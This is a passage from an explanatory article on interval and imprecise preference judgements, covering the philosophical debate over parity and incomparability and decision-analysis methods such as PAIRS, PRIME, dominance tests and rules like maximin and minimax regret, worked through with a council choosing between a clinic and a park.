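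Joshua Gert tried to account for these cases with intervals in *Value and Parity* (2004). On his view, one thing is better than another if it would be a mistake not to prefer it. People can often rationally prefer the same thing more or less strongly, so each thing has a range of rationally permissible strengths of preference. When two ranges overlap, equally well-informed people can have opposite preferences without either making a mistake. One thing is better only when the weakest permissible preference for it is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the other. Gert calls this the Range Rule, and it is the simple interval rule applied to rationally permissible preferences. His ranges therefore differ from survey ranges, whose bounds come from one respondent's answers.

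In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) raised two objections to the Range Rule. The first concerns small improvements. If two options have overlapping intervals and the one with the higher upper bound is slightly improved, the Range Rule requires its new interval to lie wholly above its old one, and therefore wholly above the other option's. The improved option must then be better than the other. But when two options are on a par, a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other.

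Her other objection concerns equality. A vase is as good as itself, so two things with identical intervals ought to be equally good. Under the Range Rule, they are equally good only when the interval is a single point. Rabinowicz replies that a person has only one strength of preference for the vase at a time and so can't prefer it to itself. This seems right, but Chang also makes the objection using an item and its exact twin. Under Gert's model, someone can prefer one of two identical vases strongly and the other weakly, which is hard to defend.

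Chang then asked whether any other interval rule could leave room for parity. She assumed that:

- intervals that don't overlap mean that the higher option is better, and only identical intervals mean that two options are equally good;
- an arrangement of intervals that means "better" must mean "worse" when we turn it upside down;
- "better" is transitive, parity holds in both directions, and two options can't stand in more than one of the four relations;
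- it is possible to improve one of two options on a par without making it better than the other.

She ruled out candidates one by one and found that only one rule meets all these assumptions. She calls it the Pareto Interval Rule. Under this rule, one option is better than another if both its bounds are at least as high as the other's and the intervals aren't identical. Two options are on a par if one interval extends past the other at both ends.

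This rule correctly ranks A+, at 5 to 9, above A, at 4 to 8. But it has trouble with three options on a par, because their intervals must be nested. Suppose the tastiness of apple juice runs from 1 to 9, orange juice from 2 to 8, and pineapple juice from 3 to 7. Anything better than both apple and pineapple juice must have a lower bound of at least 3 and an upper bound of at least 9, so it must also be better than orange juice. But a mixture of apple and pineapple could plausibly be tastier than either alone without being tastier than orange juice, because orange juice has a different sort of taste. Likewise, a mixture of any other two of the juices could be tastier than both without being tastier than the third.

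Chang concludes that if such a case is possible, intervals can't represent parity at all. Her proof derives the Pareto Interval Rule by logic, but the last step relies on her judgment about the juices. Someone who thinks a better mixture of two juices would always beat the third could keep the rule.

Rabinowicz has a more general reason to doubt it. A rule that compares lower bounds with lower bounds and upper bounds with upper bounds combines two rankings, one for each end. By a theorem he cites, such a rule can represent any order made up of the comparisons on which two complete rankings agree, but some orders need three rankings. Trips that differ in weather, food and scenery can need three if a person can rank trips that differ in only one respect, but can't say whether a small gain in one respect makes up for a small loss in another.

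He also objects that when the intervals of a better and a worse option overlap, the model lets a person permissibly prefer the worse one. For example, someone may still value A at 8 and A+ at 5. The rule correctly ranks A+ above A, but "better" no longer has the meaning Gert intended.

### Sets of permissible orderings

Rabinowicz keeps Gert's idea that value depends on which preferences are permissible, but he replaces the intervals with a set of permissible preference orderings, each covering all the options together. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ties them. They are on a par if one permissible ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. They are incomparable if no permissible ordering ranks one above the other or ties them.

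Rabinowicz's orderings differ from the economists' sets of utility functions because they need no numbers and can leave some pairs of items unranked. These gaps let Rabinowicz separate parity from incomparability. A utility function ranks every pair, so a set of them can't represent that distinction. The interval model can't either, because making an item incomparable with one thing would require giving it an empty interval, which would make it incomparable with everything.

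In Rabinowicz's view, parity can arise when several ways of weighting the attributes are equally justified but lead to opposite preferences. The resident could be in this position with the clinic and the park if she has no exact rate at which she would trade health for amenity.

He concedes that his model makes some truths about value less secure than they should be. In the model, "better" is transitive only because every permissible preference is transitive. Many people would say betterness is transitive by definition, but it is less obvious that rational preferences have to be transitive.

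Gert (2015), in *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement*, accepts that his original model had serious formal problems and offers an improved interval model. He derives it from an account of rationality based on people's responses, and argues that this helps explain why we have a concept that fits Rabinowicz's model. He now sees the three views as reinforcing one another. Because of Chang's proof, an improved interval model still requires rejecting one of her assumptions, rejecting her judgement about the juices, or using more than two bounds for each option.

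Chang and Rabinowicz also disagree about what "better" means. In her 2005 paper, Chang denies that we can define it by which choices are mistakes. Some people think it is sometimes fine to pass up the best option for one that is good enough, and although Chang doesn't share this view, she thinks a definition shouldn't rule it out. Rabinowicz answers with the case of a hotel manager who gives a poor family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. The suite is better accommodation but not better shelter, and the manager is choosing shelter. This answer works well for the hotel, but it is less clear that every example of settling for good enough involves two standards.

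### The case that preferences are complete

All of these models allow for a person who neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. *Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2021) argues that everyone's preferences are complete, even those of irrational people, so no such person exists.

Their argument rests on a principle they call Comparability: if two things both have some quality to some degree, one has it at least as much as the other. They add that preferring one thing to another means liking it more, and being indifferent means liking the two equally. If the resident has some preferences involving the clinic and some involving the park, she likes each to some degree. By Comparability, she likes one at least as much as the other, so she either prefers one or is indifferent.

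They defend the link between preferring and liking by pointing out that denying it sounds odd. "She likes the vanilla more than the chocolate, but she doesn't prefer it" seems incoherent. In Irish, Mandarin, Hindi and Finnish, the natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" also uses a comparative, such as "tea is better with me than coffee".

*The Case for Comparability* (2020), by the same three philosophers, defends Comparability itself. It argues that we need Comparability to explain inferences that everyone accepts. For example, if the lasagna is extremely tasty and the ravioli isn't, then the lasagna is tastier than the ravioli. If the two dishes could be incomparable, the lasagna might be extremely tasty and the ravioli not, without the lasagna being tastier.

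On this view the small-improvement pattern can't occur. Anyone who prefers A+ to A, and has some preferences about B, must prefer A+ to B or prefer B to A. Dorr and colleagues think that having neither preference seems possible because we confuse having no preference with not knowing what we prefer. People often can't tell which of two cuisines they would rather have for dinner, and this difficulty is unsurprising. A range would then always reflect ignorance of an exact ranking, but further questions might not uncover that ranking, since the person may be unable to find it out herself.

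Opponents can reject either premise. Some theorists say that to prefer an option is to be disposed to choose it, and a person might not be disposed to choose either of two options. Dorr and colleagues reply that dispositions come in degrees, so she must be more disposed to choose one of them or equally disposed to choose each. Rabinowicz's original account offers a better answer to this reply, because he counts only a disposition to make a reasoned choice as a preference. Someone who can't settle the conflict between her reasons, and picks an option because she has to pick something, has no preference in his sense, even if she would pick that option more often than not.

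Others think that to prefer an option is to judge it better, and it seems possible to judge neither of two options better without judging them equal. Dorr and colleagues answer that people can prefer vanilla to chocolate without being sure that vanilla is better.

The usual argument against Comparability is that options often differ in several respects and nothing settles how much each respect should count. Dorr and colleagues say that in such cases it may be vague which option is better, which is different from neither being at least as good as the other. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. It responds to the arguments that use the lasagna kind of inference, which in general form is that a good thing is always better than a thing that isn't good.

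The argument also implies that nobody ever has preferences that go round in a circle, because it treats preferring as liking more, and "likes more than" is transitive. Many theorists think that experiments have found people with such preferences. Dorr and colleagues conclude that their critics should attack the link between preferring and liking, not Comparability. That link does look like the weaker premise for an elicitor's purposes. Survey designers study what people choose and say they would pay, and the ordinary meaning of "prefer" may not settle whether those answers reflect a complete ranking.

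### What to infer when two ranges overlap

If the resident's ratio of health to amenity is anywhere from one to three, the clinic's value runs from 0.450 to 0.675, the park's from 0.525 to 0.650, and the flower garden's from 0.325 to 0.550. Every pair of ranges overlaps, but the models lead to different conclusions:

| Pair | Range Rule | Pareto Interval Rule | Set of value functions |
|---|---|---|---|
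| Park and garden | Neither is better | Park is better | Park is better |
| Clinic and garden | Neither is better | Clinic is better | Neither is better |
| Clinic and park | Neither is better | On a par | Neither is better |

The Range Rule doesn't rank the park above the garden, because the park's lowest value is below the garden's highest. But those two values come from different ratios, and the park is ahead at every ratio. The Pareto Interval Rule ranks the clinic above the garden because both of the clinic's bounds are higher, even though the garden is ahead whenever health counts less than 1.25 times as much as amenity. The set of value functions avoids both mistakes because each function uses the same ratio for all three options.

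An elicitor can still draw some conclusions from the ranges alone if their bounds are the lowest and highest values in the set. If one option is better on every function, both of its bounds must be higher. So when one range lies inside another, as the park's does inside the clinic's, neither option is better on every function. When both of one option's bounds are higher, that option may be better on every function, but the other can't be.

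These conclusions depend on the bounds being tight. A respondent who widens her range to be safe can make one range lie inside another even though she would always choose the same option. And if she has an exact value that her answers haven't revealed, "neither is better on every function" means only that they don't yet show which option is better. On the view of Dorr and colleagues, one option is better or the two are equally good, however much the ranges overlap. With a semiorder, however, overlap means that the difference is below the person's threshold, so further questions would uncover no preference.

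An elicitor can recover what separate ranges leave out by asking about the options together, such as whether the resident would rather have the park or the garden, or how much better A+ is than A. An answer of "one point, whatever A is worth" settles the second comparison. Asking every such question takes a long time, though. With ten possible consequences, Jansen and colleagues count 45 questions to learn which of each pair a person prefers, and 4,950 to compare the strengths of those preferences. One of their shortcuts is to time the answers to the simpler questions and treat a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference.

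## Turning range judgements into bounds on the options

Decision analysts usually ask a person about the attributes and work out what the answers imply for the options, so they don't have to ask about every pair of options. This only works if an additive value function fits the person's preferences.

### When an option's value is the sum of its parts

The usual condition for an additive value function is mutual preferential independence, as Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Lindstedt (2004), in *Using Intervals for Global Sensitivity and Worst Case Analyses*, explain. It means that how much of one attribute a person would give up for more of another must not depend on the levels of the remaining attributes. Suppose the council adds quiet as a third attribute and compares two plans, x and y, that are equally quiet. When it subtracts one value from the other, quiet drops out:

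V(x) − V(y) = w₁[v₁(x) − v₁(y)] + w₂[v₂(x) − v₂(y)].

Under this formula, the resident must prefer the same plan whether both sites are silent or both are next to a motorway. No additive function fits her preferences if she would give up some health benefit for a prettier place only where it is quiet enough to sit outside.

With only two attributes there is no third attribute whose level can be varied, but the formula still implies that a step up in amenity adds the same value at every level of health. Wider ranges for the weights don't help if this is false. A plan that scores 0.5 on both attributes is worth 0.5 under every set of weights, so the analyst can't allow for a resident who values it at only 0.3 because it is mediocre on both.

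### From statements to constraints

A constraint on the weights is linear if it only adds up weights multiplied by fixed numbers. Salo and Hämäläinen list five kinds of statement that people can make about weights, all of which become linear constraints. Here they are with h, a, q and c for the weights of health, amenity, quiet and cost:

| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Health matters at least as much as amenity | h ≥ a |
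| The weight of health is at least 0.1 above that of amenity | h − a ≥ 0.1 |
| Health matters at least twice as much as amenity | h ≥ 2a |
| The weight of health is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 ≤ h ≤ 0.6 |
| Health exceeds amenity by at least as much as quiet exceeds cost | h − a ≥ q − c |

A range gives two such constraints. If the resident says the weight of health is 0.1 to 0.3 higher than that of amenity, the analyst writes h − a ≥ 0.1 and h − a ≤ 0.3. Her original answer was that health matters one to three times as much as amenity. That limits the ratio h/a, which isn't linear, but multiplying by a gives the linear constraints h ≥ a and h ≤ 3a. With only these two attributes, the weight of health runs from 0.5 to 0.75, as before.

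Some natural statements don't fit this form. Salo and Hämäläinen give the example "the most important attribute is either cost or quality", which people can express in a method called RICH. Weights of 0.5 for cost, 0.1 for quality and 0.4 for a third attribute satisfy it, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. But the weights halfway between them, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, don't satisfy it, because the third attribute matters most. The analyst can treat "cost is most important" and "quality is most important" as separate cases.

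### The lowest and highest value of each option

Linear programming is a standard technique for finding the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If S is the feasible set of weights, the lowest value of option x is

min over w in S of w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

and its highest value is the maximum of the same sum. Both always occur at a corner of the feasible set. Mustajoki and colleagues illustrate a feasible set for three attributes, where the first is one to four times as important as each of the others, and the second is between half and twice as important as the third. This set has six corners. At one of them all three weights are equal, and at another the first attribute has two thirds of the weight and the others a sixth each.

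With two attributes, the feasible set is just a line with two ends. Suppose the council has drawn up new plans for the plot. The clinic now scores 0.9 on health and 0.2 on amenity, a sports park scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a garden scores 0.45 and 0.75. Writing w for the weight of health, their values are:

- clinic: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- sports park: 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w
- garden: 0.45w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 − 0.3w

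| Option | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 | Value at w = 0.75 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.550 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.55 to 0.725 |
| Sports park | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.575 | 0.575 to 0.65 |
| Garden | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.525 | 0.525 to 0.60 |

The weights used to calculate an option's highest value must sum to one. Health can have a weight of up to 0.75 and amenity up to 0.5, but they can't both be that high at once. Combining these maximum weights would put the clinic's highest value at 0.775 instead of 0.725, and a plan with perfect scores on both attributes would come out at 1.25. Salo and Hämäläinen reject this kind of interval arithmetic because it can give an option more than the total weight available.

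### Which options the ranges rule out

Mustajoki and colleagues distinguish two tests for whether one option is better than another. Absolute dominance requires the lowest value of one to be above the highest value of the other, which is the same comparison as Gert's Range Rule. Pairwise dominance compares the options under the same weights. Option x dominates y in this sense if

min over w in S of w₁[v₁(x) − v₁(y)] + … + wₙ[vₙ(x) − vₙ(y)] ≥ 0,

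and x is strictly better for at least one set of weights in S. Analysts usually mean pairwise dominance when they say "dominance".

No pair of plans passes the absolute test, since all three ranges overlap. The sports park's range and the garden's overlap from 0.575 to 0.60. But the sports park scores 0.05 higher than the garden at every w, so it dominates. The sports park scores higher on both attributes, so the council could have dropped the garden without asking about weights. In the earlier example, by contrast, the flower garden scored higher than the park on amenity, so the park's dominance depended on the resident's answer.

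The clinic's value minus the sports park's is w − 0.6. Over the resident's range, this difference goes from −0.10 to 0.15, so neither option dominates. The sports park is better when w is below 0.6, the point where health matters 1.5 times as much as amenity, and the clinic is better when w is above it. The council can either ask another question or use a rule for choosing between undominated options.

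If the resident later narrows her range, any dominance the council has already found will still hold, because an option that is ahead throughout a set of weights is also ahead throughout any smaller set within it. But results based on the weights can change if she withdraws an answer and the set grows.

If the scores also have ranges, the analyst compares the lowest scores of one option with the highest scores of the other. If each score could be wrong by 0.02 in either direction, the sports park would still beat the garden by at least 0.01. If each could be wrong by 0.03, the garden might be ahead by up to 0.01. This test may be too strict, though. If the council is unsure how many people would exercise outdoors on the plot, the health scores of both plans could be wrong in the same direction, and much of the error would cancel out.

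A dominance result is also only as reliable as the bounds behind it. Mustajoki and colleagues, who used ranges to compare responses to a nuclear accident, describe several ways to set bounds. Bounds that cover every possibility guarantee that a dominating option is best even in the worst case, but they may be so wide that nothing dominates. Tighter bounds show what would follow if the values lay within them. An analyst can also start from a single ratio and apply an error factor. For example, a factor of two turns a ratio of 3 into a range from 1.5 to 6.

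Mustajoki and colleagues warn against treating the bounds as 95% confidence intervals and attaching the same confidence to the result. If ten independent judgements each have a 95% chance of being within their bounds, the chance that all ten are is only about 60%. The option's value might still be inside its range when one judgement is outside its bounds, so the confidence in the result isn't 60% either, and calculating it requires probability distributions for the judgements.

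### Four ways of asking

PAIRS is the most direct application of these calculations. Salo and Hämäläinen (1992), in *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements*, built it by extending SMART, a method in which people give attributes points for importance. PAIRS lets people give ranges for scores and for the ratio between two weights. After each answer, the software recalculates the options' value ranges and which options dominate others.

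The interval version of the Analytic Hierarchy Process has people compare the options as well as the attributes. Someone choosing a car might say that a Honda is three to four times better than a Porsche on cost. For each attribute, the options' scores are proportional to how good they are and add up to one, so adding another car usually changes the scores of all the cars already on the list. This doesn't happen when each option has its own score on a fixed scale.

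In both methods, attributes can form a hierarchy. The overall weight of an attribute at the bottom is then the product of the weights above it, which isn't linear because those weights are unknown. Salo and Hämäläinen avoid this problem by working up from the bottom. They find each option's highest value within each branch, treat these values as fixed scores at the next level up, and repeat until they reach the top. They do the same for the lowest values.

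Their car example shows how this works. On cost, the Honda is three to four times better than the Porsche, and a Chevrolet is at least six times better than the Porsche. The Honda's share is largest when these ratios are exactly four and six, which gives it 4/(1 + 4 + 6), or about 0.36. With similar rough comparisons on performance and style, the cars' overall values narrow as the buyer says more about the attributes:

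| What the buyer has said about the attributes | Porsche | Honda | Chevrolet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.00 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 0.08 to 1.00 |
| Cost matters less than performance and less than style | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| Performance also matters at least three times as much as style | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

The Porsche comes out best even though the buyer never gives an exact ratio and many of her answers have only one bound. Salo and Hämäläinen used the absolute test, waiting for the ranges to separate. The pairwise test can sometimes finish earlier, but it would not have here, because after the first statement about the attributes the Chevrolet could still have been ahead of the Porsche by about 0.01.

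*Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2001) organises questions about differences in value into a sequence of tasks. For the plot, the council could ask how the health advantage of the clinic over the garden compares with the amenity advantage of the garden over the clinic. Suppose the resident answers that the health advantage is worth one to two times as much. The health gap is 0.45 and the amenity gap is 0.55, so health must matter between 1.22 and 2.44 times as much as amenity. This question is longer than one about the importance of health, but it is harder to misunderstand because it specifies how much health and amenity are at stake.

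In HOPIE, the method from Weber's (1985) *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information*, people rate whole options instead of attributes. The options are imaginary and combine attribute levels in a systematic way. HOPIE then finds the set of utility functions consistent with the ratings. The ratings must be on an interval scale, which means that equal gaps between ratings stand for equal differences in value. "Interval" here does not refer to a range.

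Judgements of whole options can bound weights much as judgements of ratios do. In the additive function, a plan with the best possible health score and the worst possible amenity score is worth w, the weight of health. If the resident can only place this plan between 55 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, the weight of health is between 0.55 and 0.75.

| Method | What it asks about scores | What it asks about weights | What it calculates |
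|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRS | Lowest and highest score | Range for the ratio of two weights | Value ranges and dominance |
| Interval Analytic Hierarchy Process | Range for how many times better one option is than another | Range for how many times as important one attribute is as another | Value ranges, and an index of how loose the judgements still are |
| PRIME | Bounds on scores | Range for the ratio of two differences in value | Dominance and several decision rules |
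| HOPIE | Judgements of whole imaginary options | Nothing separate, since the same judgements bound the weights | A set of utility functions, and probability distributions for the options' values |

Judging whole options seems more natural, since people do it in everyday life, but it requires the person to combine the attributes in her head. Analysts break options into attributes because combining them this way is difficult. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) raises a related criticism of the UTA family of methods, which infer value functions from rankings of whole options. Most of these methods assume that the rankings are highly consistent, and inconsistent judgements make the inferred functions unreliable.

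It is unclear which of the four methods gets closest to what people want. Salo and Hämäläinen call for simulations to find out which ways of asking work best and under what conditions. In the meantime, they advise against mixing different kinds of questions about weights, because people find a single kind easier to follow.

### When the answers contradict each other

All these calculations need at least one set of weights that agrees with every answer. Suppose the resident says that health matters one to three times as much as amenity, and that amenity matters two to four times as much as quiet, so health must matter between two and twelve times as much as quiet. If she then says that health matters at most 1.5 times as much as quiet, the feasible set is empty. Any two of her three answers are compatible, so she could easily miss the problem.

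One remedy is to change or withdraw some of the answers afterwards. In *Pairwise comparison tables within the deck of cards method* (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2020), people put blank cards between items to show how far apart they are. No cards means a gap of one unit, one card means two units, and so on. With one card between the first and second items and none between the second and third, there must be two cards between the first and third. If the person says four, an optimisation program searches for the fewest entries she could change to make the table consistent.

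In this case, she could put two cards between the first and third items, three between the first and second, or two between the second and third. Each option changes only one entry, so counting changes doesn't show which is closest to what she thinks. Corrente and colleagues therefore have her revise her answers with an analyst. Their method also accepts ranges and missing entries, in which case many tables may fit her answers.

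The choice of repair can decide the outcome. Suppose the clinic and the sports park are equally quiet. If the resident withdraws her answer about health and amenity, the other two answers imply that health matters at most 0.75 times as much as amenity, and the sports park wins. If she withdraws one of those two instead, health again matters one to three times as much as amenity, and the choice stays open.

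Salo and Hämäläinen see further drawbacks. People may be unable or unwilling to go back over their answers, and a program that removes the fewest statements may remove the ones they are most confident about. Withdrawing some answers also suggests that there were errors, but gives no assurance that the remaining answers are better. But the analyst can collect all the answers without interruption and deal with contradictions only if they arise.

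The alternative is to prevent contradictions by showing people the consistency bounds before each question. These are the lowest and highest answers that agree with all their earlier ones. Before asking about health and quiet, the software would display a range from two to twelve. Salo and Hämäläinen show that an answer keeps the feasible set non-empty if it overlaps this range. An answer that contains the whole range, such as "one to twenty times", does not narrow the set.

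The software has to recalculate the bounds for every question, but the computing time is probably a smaller problem than the bounds' influence on the answers. A resident who sees "two to twelve" may pick a figure inside that range even if she would have said 1.5, and the analyst then never learns that one of her earlier answers was wrong. This is a form of anchoring in which the numbers come from her own answers. If she insists on 1.5, she still has to work out which earlier answer to change. Salo and Hämäläinen leave open whether interval methods reduce biases in judging weights or create new ones.

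Analysts can also avoid contradictions by asking people to compare every attribute with the same reference attribute. Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Salo (2005), in *Decision Support by Interval SMART/SWING*, let people use any attribute as the reference and answer with ranges. With a single reference, the answers can't conflict, because any ratios within the ranges give weights that the analyst can scale to sum to one. However, the analyst can't detect mistakes by checking the comparisons against each other.

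Whichever method analysts use, wide ranges often leave the choice open. Narrowing them rules out more options but makes the ranges more likely to contradict each other. Analysts are still working on what to do when contradictions remain. Wang, Golden and Mazurek study the problem with numerical experiments in *Interval pairwise comparisons in the presence of infeasibilities* (2025).

### Treating the answers as evidence

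The feasible set ends up empty because the analyst treats every bound as certain. In a Bayesian model, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and updates it with each answer to get a posterior. Weights that fit an answer badly become less probable but not impossible, so there is a posterior even when no weights fit every answer. *Preference Construction* (2025), which infers preferences from choices between pairs of options, gives this tolerance of error as a reason for using Bayesian methods.

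Researchers have long used probabilities with range judgements. Basak and Basak (1996), in *Probabilistic Judgments Specified Partially in Analytic Hierarchy Process*, let experts state the probability that a comparison fell within given intervals. Mohammadi (2022), in *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems*, asks only for the interval. He assumes that every value in it is equally likely to be the person's answer and that the answers scatter around her true weights. He then estimates the probability that one attribute matters more than another, or that one option is better than another.

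In Mohammadi's model, the posterior shrinks almost to a point when someone's answers are exact and fully consistent, and it widens as the answers become less consistent. This is better than having no result, but a wide posterior can come from either vague or contradictory answers. The analyst has to look at the answers to tell which, and only contradictory answers are a reason to go back to the person about a mistake.

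Mohammadi chooses priors that have little influence on the result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Analysis Framework for Decision Making with Interval Pairwise Comparison Judgments*, instead use the prior to include the analyst's existing partial knowledge of preferences. They also provide an index of how much the new range judgements conflict with this knowledge, and settings for the prior's weight. In their examples, the probability that a preference reverses depends on the amount of conflict and on the difference in utility between the options. The examples illustrate the model's behaviour but do not show whether it recovers real people's preferences.

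A simple model shows what a prior can change. Suppose the analyst treats the two ends of the resident's range as readings that lie equally far below and above her true ratio of health to amenity, on a logarithmic scale, with some random error. With normal distributions, the best estimate r of her ratio is

log r = (log L + log U + k log p) / (2 + k),

where L and U are her bounds, p is the ratio that the prior favours, and k is how much the prior counts compared with one bound. Her bounds are one and three. If the prior counts for nothing, the estimate is the square root of three, about 1.73, and the clinic is ahead because the ratio is above 1.5. Now suppose that earlier information suggests health and amenity matter equally, and that the analyst gives it as much influence as one of her bounds. The estimate falls to the cube root of three, about 1.44, which puts the sports park ahead.

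If the earlier information is good, this is an improvement because the council can use what it knows without asking the resident again. But the recommendation then depends partly on something she didn't say in this interview, so the council should check whether the recommendation changes when the prior is given less weight. Salo and Hämäläinen also doubt that people can make Bayesian inferences of this kind without a lot of help, and think specifying all the probabilities would take too much effort.

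The estimate also assumes that she has an exact ratio. If her preference is imprecise, the feasible set describes it better than an estimate of 1.44 or 1.73 does. Either way, no prior on the weights can put the garden ahead of the sports park, which is better by 0.05 whatever the weights are.

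## Choosing when the ranges leave more than one option open

The council has dropped the garden, but the clinic and the sports park both remain because they tie at a weight of 0.6, which is inside the resident's range. If the council can't or doesn't want to ask more questions, it needs a decision rule, which is a procedure for picking one of the options that dominance hasn't ruled out.

### Five rules for the same range

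Write V(x, w) for the value of option x under the weights w, and S for the feasible set, where the weight of health runs from 0.5 to 0.75. Salo and Hämäläinen list the following rules among others:

| Rule | What to compute for each option | Clinic | Sports park | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (largest wins) | min over w in S of V(x, w) | 0.55 | 0.575 | Sports park |
| Maximax (largest wins) | max over w in S of V(x, w) | 0.725 | 0.65 | Clinic |
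| Midpoint (largest wins) | ½ [min V(x, w) + max V(x, w)] | 0.6375 | 0.6125 | Clinic |
| Central weight (largest wins) | V(x, c), where c is the centre of S | 0.6375 | 0.6125 | Clinic |
| Minimax regret (smallest wins) | max over w in S and options y of [V(y, w) − V(x, w)] | 0.10 | 0.15 | Clinic |

Maximin is cautious and maximax is optimistic, but both compare values that arise under different weights. The clinic has its lowest value when health and amenity have equal weight, while the sports park has its lowest value when health has three times the weight of amenity, so the two lowest values can't occur together. Regret avoids this problem because it is the difference between two options' values under the same weights.

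Four of the five rules favour the clinic, but this is weak support because three of those four were bound to give the same result. With only two attributes, each option's value changes in a straight line as the weight of health rises, so the midpoint of its values is always its value at the central weight. If there are also only two options, the one with the higher value at that weight always has the smaller maximum regret.

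The rules can disagree when another option is added. Suppose someone proposes a nurse's cabin in a small garden. It scores 0.66 on health and 0.55 on amenity, so its value ranges from 0.605 to 0.6325. Maximin now selects the cabin because it has the highest guaranteed value. Minimax regret also selects it because the council could lose at most 0.0925 by choosing it, which is the smallest maximum loss of any option. The midpoint and central-weight rules still select the clinic.

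### Counting how often each option comes first

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) draws weights at random many times and records how often each option comes first. An option's share of first places is its acceptability index. If every weight of health from 0.5 to 0.75 is equally likely, the clinic comes first in 60% of draws. If every ratio from one to three is equally likely, it comes first in 75%. If the logarithm of the ratio is spread evenly, it comes first in 63%. The council can't determine which percentage to use from the resident's two numbers.

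The original version of SMAA doesn't need her two numbers, because it draws from all possible weights. The sports park would come first in 60% of the draws and the clinic in 40%. Salo and Hämäläinen object that an option can come first under a large set of weights that the person would never accept, so the analyst has to check those weights against her preferences.

They also object that this version can only recommend options that are best under some weights. The nurse's cabin is never best, so its index is zero, although it is never far behind. It comes closest at a weight of 0.6, where it is worth 0.616 and the other two are worth 0.62. Salo and Hämäläinen note that later versions also take lower rankings into account and can recommend an option like this one.

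An acceptability index ignores how much an option wins by. The expected-value rule takes this into account by averaging each option's value over the distribution. If the scores are fixed, the rule needs only the average weights, because

E[V(x)] = E[w₁]v₁(x) + E[w₂]v₂(x) + … + E[wₙ]vₙ(x).

The clinic leads by 0.025 if the weights are evenly spread and by about 0.053 if the ratios are. In the earlier example, which had different scores, the same two assumptions led to opposite choices.

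### New options and new scales

Some rules can reverse the order of two options when a third one appears. Suppose the council is again choosing between only the clinic and the sports park when it receives a plan for a wildflower meadow, which scores 0.42 on health and 1.0 on amenity. The meadow is worth 0.71 at equal weights, so the most the council could lose by choosing the clinic rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The maximum loss stays at 0.15 for the sports park and is 0.16 for the meadow, so minimax regret now selects the sports park instead of the clinic.

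The switch is defensible, since the meadow is something the council could miss out on. But it also means that a supporter of the sports park could get her way by proposing a meadow. SMAA has the same weakness. In an example from Salo and Hämäläinen, one option comes first under 54% of all weights and its rival under 46%. Adding a third option changes these figures to 31% and 38%, which puts the rival ahead. Maximin, maximax, midpoints and fixed central weights can't produce such reversals, because each option's figure depends on that option alone. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest that people who find reversals unacceptable should choose by one of these rules and use regret only to decide whether to keep asking questions.

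These four rules have another weakness, which they share with regret and SMAA. Their advice can depend on where the scales begin and end. Suppose the council had set the top of the health scale at a benefit twice as large. The clinic's health score would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and the sports park's from 0.5 to 0.25. The full health scale would now cover twice as much, so the resident would say that it matters two to six times as much as amenity instead of one to three times. Her preferences are the same, but two of the rules change their advice:

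| Measure | Clinic | Sports park | Choice on the old scale | Choice on the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | 0.367 | 0.329 | Sports park | Clinic |
| Highest value | 0.414 | 0.433 | Clinic | Sports park |
| Midpoint | 0.390 | 0.381 | Clinic | Clinic |
| Maximum regret | 0.067 | 0.086 | Clinic | Clinic |

This happens because the weights must still sum to one. On the new scale, values fall by a third at the low end of her range and by three sevenths at the high end. At any one ratio, both options' values shrink by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. But a rule that compares a value at one ratio with a value at another can give a different answer on the new scale. Punkka and Salo (2014), in *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models*, point out that recommendations don't depend on the scale when the person's preferences are completely specified.

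The choice can also depend on the unit of measurement under the midpoint and regret rules. Punkka (2012), in *Rank-based information in multiattribute decision and efficiency analysis*, gives an example with two fruit baskets. The first holds an apple and two oranges, and the second holds two apples and an orange. The person thinks an orange is worth between half an apple and two apples. Measured in apples, the first basket is worth 2 to 5 and the second 2.5 to 4. Measured in oranges, the first is worth 2.5 to 4 and the second 2 to 5. Maximin selects the second basket if the analyst counts in apples and the first if she counts in oranges. Maximax, midpoints and minimax regret select the first if she counts in apples and the second if she counts in oranges.

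Punkka proves that this can happen whenever neither of two options dominates the other and the attributes' value changes continuously. An analyst can then always find a scale on which maximin favours whichever option she likes. The same is true of maximax, and of minimax regret under a mild further condition on what the person has said. The acceptability index also depends on the scale. In the fruit example, the first basket's index is 44% if the scales end at two apples and four oranges, and 62% if they end at twelve apples and two oranges.

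Choosing a scale for regret requires a further judgement about which losses are equally bad, and the resident's range doesn't supply it. An analyst can argue that some scales are more natural than others. If the council could state every loss in pounds, for example, it would have a reason to measure regret in pounds, but it would still be making that judgement.

### The best and worst rank an option can reach

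Punkka's remedy is to report ranks instead of values. An option's ranking interval runs from the best to the worst rank it reaches as the weights vary over the feasible set:

best rank of x = 1 + min over w in S of the number of options with V(y, w) > V(x, w),

worst rank of x = max over w in S of the number of options with V(y, w) ≥ V(x, w),

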